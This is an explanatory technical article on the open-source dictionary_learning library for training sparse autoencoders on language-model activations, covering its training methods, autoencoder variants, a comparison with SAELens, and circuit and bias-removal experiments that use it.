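# dictionary_learning: an open-source library for training sparse autoencoders

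## What the library does and how it trains a sparse autoencoder

`dictionary_learning` is an open-source Python library for training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to break the larger network's internal activity into pieces a person may be able to understand. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller started the library in 2023 in David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, and Adam Karvonen later joined as a developer. Its users mostly work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. They train their own autoencoders or download ones the library's developers have already trained.

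### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each part of the model outputs a vector of numbers called its activation. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains an MLP block that processes one token at a time. Researchers call each number in the block's hidden layer a neuron. The obvious way to study a model is to pick a neuron and see which texts activate it.

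A single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a way to find these directions. It learns a large set of them, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature, and has a direction and a strength on a given token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used this method to extract many interpretable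 features from a one-layer transformer, and `dictionary_learning` follows its approach closely.

Researchers now disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Cammarata thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood as they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a sparsity measure from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*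 (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These results concern the hidden neurons of MLP blocks. They apply less directly to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, because it has no such neurons. The residual stream is one of the most common places to train sparse autoencoders.

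### The autoencoder and its loss

The basic autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation `x` and computes a strength for every feature:

`f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)`

`E` is a matrix with one row per feature, `b` and `c` are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is how most features come to be switched off. The decoder adds the directions of the active features back together, each weighted by its strength:

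`x̂ = D f + b`

Each column of `D` is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

`loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁`

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant `λ`. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features on every token and reconstruct `x` very well without explaining anything. Researchers want to keep the number of active features low, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the summed strengths instead. This also reduces the strengths of features that should be active. In a test bundled with the library, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions are about a quarter shorter than the originals, partly because of the penalty. Later autoencoder variants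 try to avoid this shrinkage.

The library's README, *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations* (Marks, Karvonen and Mueller), gives an example that uses the output of an MLP block in Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model from EleutherAI. The output has 512 numbers, and the dictionary has 16 times as many features, or 8,192. The encoder matrix therefore has 8,192 × 512 entries, about 4.2 million. The decoder matrix has the same number, and the offsets bring the total to 8,397,312 parameters. The whole language model has about 70 million, so a dictionary for one output of one layer is about an eighth of its size.

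### Where the library came from

Marks and Mueller (2023) announced the code and a batch of trained dictionaries in a forum post, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They wanted to work on "a downstream application of dictionary learning" but had no dictionaries to use. The post appeared after the Anthropic paper of 4 October 2023, and another post had linked to it by 21 December. The circuit-tracing study *Sparse Feature Circuits* followed in 2024.

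An older README by Marks and Mueller lists them as the developers, and the newest README adds Karvonen. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. As of May 2026, PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, had one release, version 0.1.0 of 12 February 2025. SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning*, an undated snapshot taken no later than February 2026, shows 322 GitHub stars, a commit from two weeks earlier, and no new issues or pull requests in the preceding month. The library appears to be a lightly maintained research codebase.

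The change list for that release in *saprmarks/dictionary_learning* (2025) includes a switch to "the correct standard SAE reconstruction loss". Standard autoencoders trained before the fix therefore minimised a somewhat different quantity, which matters when comparing old results with new ones. A value of `λ` that worked before the fix will not necessarily work now.

### A training run

To start a run, the user chooses a model and a submodule, which is the part of the model whose activations the autoencoder will learn to reconstruct. The library accesses those activations through nnsight, a package that Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and others develop in Bau's group. nnsight runs a model and lets the user save activations at any chosen point or overwrite them, as later experiments do to switch features off.

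The activations then go into a buffer. Marks and Mueller had no room to store them all, because 800 million tokens at 512 32-bit numbers each take up about 1.6 terabytes for a single layer. They used an approach from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda instead. The `ActivationBuffer` runs the model on a few thousand passages of text, stores the activations and returns them in random batches. Once it is half empty, it runs the model on new text and refills. Random batches also mix activations from different documents. Neighbouring tokens in a passage tend to have related activations, so a batch from a single document would pull the autoencoder toward that document.

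Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used the library on image models in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, and their public code includes a lightly adapted copy of its source. The end-to-end test in that copy is a small training run. It keeps 1,280 passages of 128 tokens in the buffer, or 163,840 activations, and draws 8,192 at a time. It trains on 10 million tokens, which takes 1,220 steps.

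A trainer is the class that holds the loss and update rule for one kind of autoencoder. At each step, it encodes and decodes the batch, computes the loss and its gradient, and updates the weights with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight using running averages of past gradients. A user can pass the library several trainers at once, and each receives the same batch. This avoids running the language model again for every setting of `λ` and makes comparisons fairer. For each autoencoder, the library saves the settings to one file before training starts and the weights to another when the run ends.

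### What goes wrong in training, and the fixes

An autoencoder could keep lowering this loss without becoming any sparser, because halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The standard trainer prevents this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Before each step, its version of Adam removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten a direction, and after the step it rescales the directions to that length.

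Dead features are a harder problem. ReLU passes back no gradient when it outputs zero, so a feature that never activates never learns, and it permanently takes up space in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling, and the library offers a version of their scheme. At a fixed interval, the trainer finds features that have been inactive for more than half of that interval. It picks activations from the current batch, favouring the ones the autoencoder reconstructs worst, and sets each dead feature's direction to match one of them. It also sets the feature's encoder weights to a scaled-down copy of the same activation, sets its offset to zero, and resets Adam's running averages for it. Resampling is off by default and, according to a comment in the code, rarely used in practice.

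Adam itself caused some of the dead features. Its running averages are based on little data in the first few steps, and Marks and Mueller found that it killed too many features before the averages settled. They added a warm-up that raises the learning rate linearly from zero, over 1,000 steps by default. The library now repeats this warm-up after each resampling, an idea from a commenter on the forum post. A similar warm-up raises the L1 penalty from zero over 2,000 steps. The README gives no reason for it, but it is probably meant to let features learn to represent something useful before the penalty takes effect.

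The right value of `λ` also depends on the scale of the activations. If activations are ten times as large in one layer as in another, the squared error is a hundred times as large but the L1 penalty only ten times, so the same `λ` has a tenth of the relative effect. The user then has to search for a new value for every layer. With normalisation switched on, the library estimates the average squared length of the activations from about a hundred batches and divides the activations by its square root, so that the average becomes 1. Before saving, it multiplies the autoencoder's offsets by the same factor. ReLU scales in proportion to its input, so this is enough for the saved autoencoder to work on raw activations. Marks and Mueller did not have this option for their first dictionaries, and most of their statistics get worse in later layers, which they tentatively attribute to activations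 growing through the model.

They also tried "MLP stretchers", autoencoders trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The results seemed decent, but they did not pursue the idea. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an entropy penalty, the resulting features either never fired or fired on nearly everything.

### How to tell whether a dictionary is any good

The library reports several statistics, including L0, the average number of features active on a token, and the share of live features, the fraction of the dictionary that activates at least once in a sample of tokens. For the current dictionaries, Marks and colleagues used a sample of only 8,192 random tokens. A specific feature might fire on just one token in 20,000, which gives it about a two in three chance of not activating in the sample, so the measured share of live features is too low.

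Loss recovered is a measure of whether the reconstruction keeps what the language model needs. The library runs the model normally and records its prediction loss, `H_orig`. It runs the model again with the activation replaced by its reconstruction, which gives `H*`, and once more with the activation replaced by zeros, which gives `H0`. Then:

`loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)`

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. In the end-to-end test of a standard autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the loss is 3.336 for the untouched model, 5.208 with the reconstruction and 13.252 with zeros. The score is therefore (5.208 − 13.252) / (3.336 − 13.252), or about 0.81.

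That sounds better than it is. A rise in loss from 3.336 to 5.208 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 6.5 times less probability than before. The score still reaches 81% because the zero baseline is so bad. Blind guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, and the model with its residual stream zeroed does worse than that. (The autoencoder had a very short training run whose only purpose is to check that the code works, so the low quality is no mark against the library.)

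The baseline also makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare. In the README's tables for layer 3, the MLP dictionary recovers 94% of the loss and the residual stream dictionary 95%, but the residual stream reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.58, almost five times the 0.12 from the MLP reconstruction. The percentages are close because zeroing one MLP block does limited damage, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far. The increase in loss, which the README also lists, is safer for comparing them.

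### The released Pythia dictionaries

The 2023 release included two sets of dictionaries trained on MLP outputs from Pythia-70m, using about 800 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The set `0_8192` has 8,192 features per dictionary and an L1 penalty of 0.001, while `1_32768` has 32,768 features per dictionary and a penalty of 0.003. In a 2024 edit to the post, Marks and Mueller directed readers to better dictionaries in the repository, which now offers the set `10_32768`. This set was trained on 2 billion tokens and also covers the residual stream and the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Its nineteen dictionaries have about 640 million parameters in total, nine times as many as Pythia-70m.

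| Set | Activations | Layer | L0 | Live features | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0_8192` | MLP output | 0 | 10 | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| `0_8192` | MLP output | 3 | 175 | 58.8% | 90.2% |
| `0_8192` | MLP output | 5 | 235 | 67.2% | 97.2% |
| `1_32768` | MLP output | 0 | 3 | 17.4% | 94.6% |
| `1_32768` | MLP output | 3 | 40 | 22.6% | 76.5% |
| `1_32768` | MLP output | 5 | 44 | 13.0% | 93.1% |
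| `10_32768` | MLP output | 0 | 5 | 40% | 99% |
| `10_32768` | MLP output | 3 | 160 | 25% | 94% |
| `10_32768` | MLP output | 5 | 102 | 35% | 97% |
| `10_32768` | Attention output | 3 | 169 | 13% | 93% |
| `10_32768` | Residual stream | 3 | 68 | 22% | 95% |

Marks and Mueller called their 2023 dictionaries "decent, but not amazing" and described problems with both sets. In the later layers of `0_8192`, far too many features fire at once because a cluster of them is active on a large share of all tokens. They guessed, with very low confidence, that resampling caused this. It last happened at step 90,000 of 100,000, and new features start out firing very often and may need more than 10,000 steps to fire less often. In `1_32768`, the penalty was too strong and killed most of the features. Individual features in `1_32768` still seemed easier to interpret, though Marks and Mueller found it hard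 to tell. They suspected that the frequently active features in `0_8192` were uninterpretable and mainly helped with reconstruction, which would make that set's statistics misleadingly good.

Features outside the busy cluster can be quite specific. One in layer 3 of `0_8192` fires on the line break that ends the "field of the invention" section of a patent application, after which the next heading is nearly always the same. Another seems to fire on the "is" in "this is". A third, active on 3.5% of tokens, fires on bits of LaTeX, words between full stops in web addresses, and other things with no obvious connection.

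In the comments under the post, Marks tested the suspicion about frequently active features. He took the layer 3 dictionary from `0_8192` and deleted every feature active on more than 3.8% of tokens. That removed 2,041 features, a quarter of the dictionary, and reduced L0 from 175 to just under 40, about the same as the `1_32768` dictionary for that layer. He had predicted that loss recovered would be around 72%, compared with 76.5% for the `1_32768` dictionary. It was 77.9%, even though the reconstruction error was worse.

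Marks took this as a sign that the busy features disproportionately reconstruct parts of the activation that the model doesn't use. The deleted features made up more than three quarters of all feature activity, but deleting them lowered loss recovered by 12 points. This partly supports his interpretation, since the drop is much smaller than their share of activity, though it isn't negligible. The test also covered only one layer of a very small model. Marks suggested that it might be better to train with too weak a penalty and prune the busy features afterwards, and he invited others to try.

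The newer set still has the problem. One commenter found that in Pythia-70m, an L0 (the number of features active per token) above 100 gives mostly features with several unrelated meanings. By that rule of thumb, all six attention dictionaries in `10_32768` are too dense, with L0 between 127 and 215. The MLP dictionaries for layers 3 and 5 are also too dense, though layer 5's is only just over the limit. Most of the residual stream dictionaries are below 100. Those after the embedding layer have an L0 between 54 and 72, except layer 2's, which is 108.

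## Autoencoder variants in the library, and how it compares with SAELens

The L1 penalty in the standard autoencoder weakens features that should be active. It also gives the user no direct control over L0, so reaching a particular L0 means trying several values of `λ`. The library has trainers for several newer variants, most of which address one or both problems.

### How trainers and autoencoders fit together

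The code keeps each autoencoder separate from its trainer. The autoencoder encodes and decodes activations, and every variant uses the same methods for this, so a user can swap one for another without rewriting the analysis. The trainer contains the parts needed only during training. Two trainers that differ only in the loss can share one autoencoder class.

All the trainers in a run receive the same batches in the same order, so differences between variants can't come from the data. The trainers take turns on each batch, so each additional autoencoder adds time and memory. In an undated forum note, Karvonen estimates that training six autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on 200 million tokens with Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B takes about six hours on an RTX 3090 graphics card and costs $1.20. Each autoencoder has about 75 million parameters. With gradients and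 Adam's running averages, that takes about 1.2 GB in 32-bit numbers, so all six need about 7 GB of the card's 24.

### Changing the penalty

Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing in 2024, in work on models trained on board games. It starts with the L1 penalty and gradually turns it into something closer to a count of active features:

`penalty = λ Σ fᵢᵖ`

With `p = 1`, this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and the penalty on a feature with strength 4 is 16 times the penalty on one with strength 0.25. As `p` approaches 0, the penalty becomes about the same for every active feature. At `p = 1/9`, the lowest value in the default schedule, the penalties on these two features are 1.17 and 0.86, so weakening the strong one reduces its penalty very little. Starting with a low `p` would be risky because the penalty would then push the weakest features toward zero most strongly, including those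 that have only begun to form.

In the copy of the library that Pach and colleagues used, the trainer keeps `p` at 1 for the first 15,000 steps, then lowers it eight times by equal amounts. Each time, it rescales `λ` to keep the total penalty about the same. By default, it also raises the sum to the power `1/p`. This brings back part of the original problem, since halving every feature strength again halves the penalty. The user can switch to the plain sum.

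Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed in 2024, compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. The encoder computes a gate score and a strength for every feature, and a feature is active only if its gate score is positive. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it no longer pushes the strengths down.

The on/off decision passes back no gradient, so the reconstruction error can't train the gate to select features. The trainer therefore adds a second reconstruction of `x`, made directly from the gate scores, and penalises its error too. It holds the decoder fixed in this term so that only the real reconstruction trains the feature directions. The library also has a trainer that combines gates with p-annealing and uses the plain sum by default.

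### Thresholds and fixed counts

JumpReLU, also from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives every feature its own learned threshold `θᵢ`. If `zᵢ` is the encoder's score for a feature before any switching off, then:

`fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0`

An ordinary ReLU can set scores below 0.5 to zero only by subtracting 0.5 from every score, which turns a score of 3 into 2.5. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.5 sets the same scores to zero but leaves the 3 unchanged.

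Learning the thresholds is awkward because a tiny change in a threshold has no effect unless a score lies right next to it. The trainer therefore estimates the gradient from scores in a narrow window around the threshold, 0.001 wide by default. Instead of an L1 penalty it uses `λ(L0/target − 1)²`, with a user-chosen target that defaults to 20. At that default, the penalty is `λ` for an L0 of 40 and `λ/4` for an L0 of 10, so it also penalizes having too few active features.

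TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and simply keep the `k` highest scores on each token:

`f = TopK(ReLU(z))`

As the researcher Sam Stevens points out, keeping only the top `k` features lets the user choose L0 directly instead of tuning `λ`. There is also no penalty on strength that would shrink the features. The main risk is dead features, because a feature outside the top `k` gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The trainer finds features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens and uses the strongest of them to reconstruct what the main reconstruction missed. This extra loss, which has a weight of 1/32, can't revive a feature whose score is negative on every token, because ReLU has already set that score to zero.

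The library's end-to-end test trains a TopK and a standard autoencoder on the same batches from Pythia-70m, with 4,096 features each. Their L0 is similar, at 40 for TopK and 37 for standard. TopK recovers 95% of the loss, compared with 81%, and its reconstructions are about 5% shorter than the originals, compared with about 25%. The theory predicts this difference in shrinkage, but the comparison is unfair to the standard autoencoder. The standard trainer warms up the learning rate for the first 1,000 of 1,220 steps, while the TopK trainer has no warm-up and a higher rate throughout.

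TopK also uses the same number of features for every token, even though some tokens need more than others. BatchTopK sets only the average number per token across a batch. Suppose a batch has two tokens and `k = 2`. The first token's scores are 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the second's are 2, 1, 0 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the whole batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

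This would be inconvenient after training, because a token's features would depend on the other tokens in its batch. The trainer therefore keeps a running average of the lowest surviving score in each batch, which is 2 in the example. The finished autoencoder uses this average as a fixed threshold and keeps every score above it. It is effectively a JumpReLU autoencoder with the same threshold for every feature, and its L0 on new text may differ somewhat from `k`.

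In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU. They say its advantage over JumpReLU is that users can set L0 directly, without a compute-intensive search. That advantage matters less in this library because its JumpReLU trainer also accepts a target L0. Karvonen recommends BatchTopK as a good default.

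### Matryoshka autoencoders

A larger dictionary should capture more concepts, but it can also lose general ones. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for poodles. Training for sparsity favors using one feature over two, so the poodle feature may come to include the dog direction, and the dog feature then stops firing on poodles. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who looks at the dog feature will think it detects dogs and won't know that it misses poodles. The general feature can also split into several specific ones and disappear.

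*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) addresses this by training nested dictionaries together. With dictionaries of 128, 256 and 1,024 features, for example, the first 128 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 256 and the full 1,024, and the loss adds up the three errors. A dog feature among the first 128 still has to activate on poodles even if a later feature represents them, because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without that later feature.

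The extra constraint makes the full reconstruction worse. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a forum post about the method, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct Gemma-2-2B's activations less well than BatchTopK ones, but they have a similar effect on the model's prediction loss and much less absorption. That seems a good trade for anyone who wants to interpret individual features.

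The library has a trainer for Matryoshka autoencoders, although it isn't among the seven trainers that Marks and colleagues list in the packaged README. Karvonen includes it among eight tested implementations, and the copy of the library in Pach and colleagues' project imports it. That copy also has a second standard trainer that the README omits. Its penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of that feature's decoder direction, so the trainer doesn't need to keep the directions at length 1.

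### How SAELens differs

SAELens is another open-source Python library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders. Version 6, which piwheels' *sae-lens* dates to 14 July 2025, was a major restructuring. According to the SAELens migration guide, it gave each variant its own classes and options, made the training code independent of language models, and removed many old settings. The separate classes and options brought SAELens closer to the design `dictionary_learning` already had.

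| | `dictionary_learning` | SAELens |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or maintainers | Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen, Aaron Mueller | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong, David Chanin |
| Usual access to models | nnsight | TransformerLens |
| Packaged releases | One, in February 2025 | Ten between 13 and 28 October 2025 alone |
| Documentation | A README and a 30-minute demonstration | A website with guides and five tutorials |
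| Pretrained autoencoders | Its own Pythia-70m set, plus JumpReLU ones from SAELens | A catalogue from several organisations, plus any trained with SAELens on Hugging Face |

The TransformerLens library gives the parts of different language models the same names, so the output of the first MLP block is `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` whichever model the user loads. nnsight uses the model's original names, which vary between model families. The helper function in `dictionary_learning` that finds the residual stream supports only Pythia and Gemma models, so the user has to add a line of code for any other model.

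This difference matters less once training is over. Autoencoders from either library accept activations from any source, and the SAELens documentation shows how to use its autoencoders with nnsight or Hugging Face Transformers. Neither library restricts training to language models. For example, Pach and colleagues trained on image activations by giving `dictionary_learning` a data loader instead of its usual buffer.

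The two libraries cover most of the same variants. SAELens has training classes for standard, gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, and it added Matryoshka training on 13 October 2025 (SAELens, *Releases*, 2025). Five days later, another release changed that code to match the version in `dictionary_learning`. SAELens also offers a JumpReLU training method from Anthropic. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that autoencoders trained this way seem to beat BatchTopK at high L0 on a test of how well a few features identify a concept. The migration guide lists no equivalent of p-annealing.

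The two libraries may train the same type of autoencoder differently. The TopK and BatchTopK trainers in `dictionary_learning` set the decoder offset to a kind of median of the first batch, while SAELens always starts it at zero. For JumpReLU, version 6 of SAELens widened the default gradient window from 0.001 to 0.05 so that the thresholds would respond more during training, but Pach and colleagues' copy of `dictionary_learning` still uses 0.001. The right width depends on the scale of the activations. When published results from the two libraries differ, these settings may be the cause rather than the variant, so they are worth checking first.

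### Changing the code

Karvonen describes `dictionary_learning` as "simple and hackable" and says that a new variant fits in a single file of about 350 lines. For example, the BatchTopK file contains the autoencoder, the loss, the treatment of dead features and the update step, so a reader can follow the whole method in one place. However, the TopK file repeats much of this code, so anyone who fixes a bug in the duplicated code has to fix it in both files.

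SAELens uses inheritance instead. Its guide *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* builds a Matryoshka version of TopK in fewer than fifty lines by extending the existing TopK class, adding the inner reconstruction errors to its loss and registering the result under a new name. Inheritance takes less work for a small change to a known method, but for a more unusual method the user has to understand what the parent classes do and which parts to override.

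The documentation for `dictionary_learning` is a bigger obstacle for newcomers. Besides the missing trainers, the training example in the README leaves out the number of steps, the layer and the model name. The standard trainer in Pach and colleagues' copy requires all three, so the example would stop with an error there. According to a note in their copy, the library is meant to be a subfolder of a user's own project, which may explain why there has been only one packaged release. A user who installs that release misses later changes in the repository.

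Long training runs are also easier in SAELens, which added the ability to resume from a checkpoint in October 2025. Checkpoints in `dictionary_learning` contain only the autoencoder's weights, without Adam's running averages or the position in the data, so an interrupted run can't continue exactly where it stopped. Karvonen also notes that the library doesn't support training across several GPUs. He tried custom GPU code for TopK but abandoned it because it brought no significant speed-up and made the code more complicated.

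### Using the two together

Users of `dictionary_learning` can load a JumpReLU autoencoder from SAELens by giving its release name and identifier, if both packages are installed. Marks and colleagues call this support limited, but it probably also covers autoencoders trained with BatchTopK. SAELens saves these in JumpReLU form so that they work on batches of any size, according to its *Training SAEs*. SAELens users can in turn write a loader for autoencoders from other libraries.

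SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, has a script for evaluating autoencoders trained with `dictionary_learning`. The library also includes reproducible baselines for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, so someone who invents a new variant can train it, run the same tests and compare its scores with those of existing variants.

`dictionary_learning` is the better choice for a researcher who wants to try a new training method on a small or medium-sized model, or compare several methods on identical data. SAELens is better for someone who mainly wants to study existing autoencoders, needs tutorials, or expects to rely on regular updates. It was still gaining features in 2026, including a benchmark with 16,000 synthetic features (Neuronpedia, 2026). These recommendations are based on the libraries' documentation and code, which don't show which one trains faster or produces better autoencoders.

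## Intervention experiments on circuits and on fine-tuning

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations well even if the model doesn't use the individual features in it. Loss recovered can't show what any single feature does, because researchers compute it by replacing a whole activation at once. To test a single feature, they change its activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. If the model gets worse at choosing plural verbs when a supposed plural-noun feature is turned off, it was probably using that feature. This doesn't prove that the label is right, because a feature with a somewhat different meaning could have the same effect on the texts in the experiment.

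### How to find a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used interventions to find circuits, the small parts of a model's computation that produce particular behaviours. The experiments studied Pythia-70m with this library's `10_32768` dictionaries, and the paper's code repository has a download link for them. The ICLR version (2025) added Gemma-2-2B. Because the Gemma dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public set from Google DeepMind, rather than from this library, the Gemma results are evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

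To insert an autoencoder into the model, the method splits each activation into features and an error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

`x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε`

Here `fᵢ` is a feature's strength, `vᵢ` is its direction and `ε` is the error. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so the model's output stays the same, but each feature is now a step in the computation that a researcher can alter separately. The errors account for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70m's activations. Dropping them would change the model under study, so the method keeps each error vector as a node in the circuit, alongside the features. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their effects show how much of a behaviour the dictionaries miss.

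A node's importance is its indirect effect on some measure `m` of the output. Take the clean input "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers", and let `m` be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature with activation `a` is the change in `m` when the model reads the clean input but the feature takes its value from the patch input:

`IE = m(x_clean | a = a_patch) − m(x_clean)`

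Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, and the Pythia dictionaries have more than 600,000 features for each token. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the gradient:

`IE ≈ (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)`

Suppose a singular-noun feature has strength 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect of changing the strength from 3 to 0 is −0.4 × (0 − 3) = 1.2, which would multiply the odds of "are" over "is" by about 3.3. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features.

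The estimate assumes that `m` changes linearly between the two values. This works well for most nodes but underestimates effects in the earliest layers. The experiments therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. The method then keeps the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold and uses a similar estimate to select the connections between them. When there is no natural patch input, the feature's patch value is zero.

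### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with the subject. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The parents are". In a harder one, a relative clause with its own noun separates them, as in "The athlete that the managers like does".

To check a circuit `C`, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the full model's performance remained:

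`faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))`

`M` is the full model and `∅` is a circuit with no nodes. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The check leaves out roughly the first third of the model because early nodes respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuits.

About 100 nodes in feature circuits explained most of Pythia-70m's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half of performance. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' ability to do the task, while the same damage required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

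This comparison favors the features in two ways. An error node is a vector, while a neuron is a single number. Performance dropped sharply when Marks and colleagues left out the error nodes of the residual stream, and less when they left out only the MLP and attention errors, so the small circuits depend partly on nodes that nobody can interpret. They also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues' finding that hidden MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features therefore doesn't contradict this result, and a circuit of hidden neurons might need far fewer than 1,500 neurons.

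For sentences with a relative clause, the circuits in both Pythia and Gemma detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. A second pathway carries this information to the end of the clause, using features that detect clause boundaries. Gemma also has features that track the main noun's grammatical number through a whole noun phrase. Marks and colleagues had to keep these circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labelled parts leave about four fifths of the performance unexplained.

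Marks and colleagues also automated the process for Pythia-70m by clustering text from The Pile and finding a circuit for each cluster, which gave thousands of circuits. One cluster contains sequences such as numbered chapters. Its circuit combines general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that detect a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A". They consider evaluating these circuits an open problem.

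### Removing gender from a classifier

SHIFT is a more practical test of whether people can understand features well enough to edit a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could score perfectly using only gender. They found the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, inspected its features one by one, and zeroed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. As an optional extra step, they retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

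They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in the Pythia circuit and 43 of 46 in the Gemma circuit. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
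|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
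| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as automatically choosing those with the largest effect on gender accuracy, which did use balanced labels. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because they found almost none interpretable. Choosing neurons automatically worked poorly because the neurons that mattered most for gender also mattered for profession.

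The strongest competitor is the concept bottleneck, which lets a classifier see only how closely a text matches each of a set of concepts. SHIFT with retraining beats it by 21 points on the worst group for Pythia, but by only 6 for Gemma. The random baseline is probably too easy to beat. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, most would rarely be active on these biographies, and removing them would have little effect. Removing features chosen at random from the circuit would be a better control. The people judging the features had also designed the test, so they knew that gender was the problem. In real use, people may not know what to look for. SAEBench later turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders.

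### Comparing a base model with its chat version

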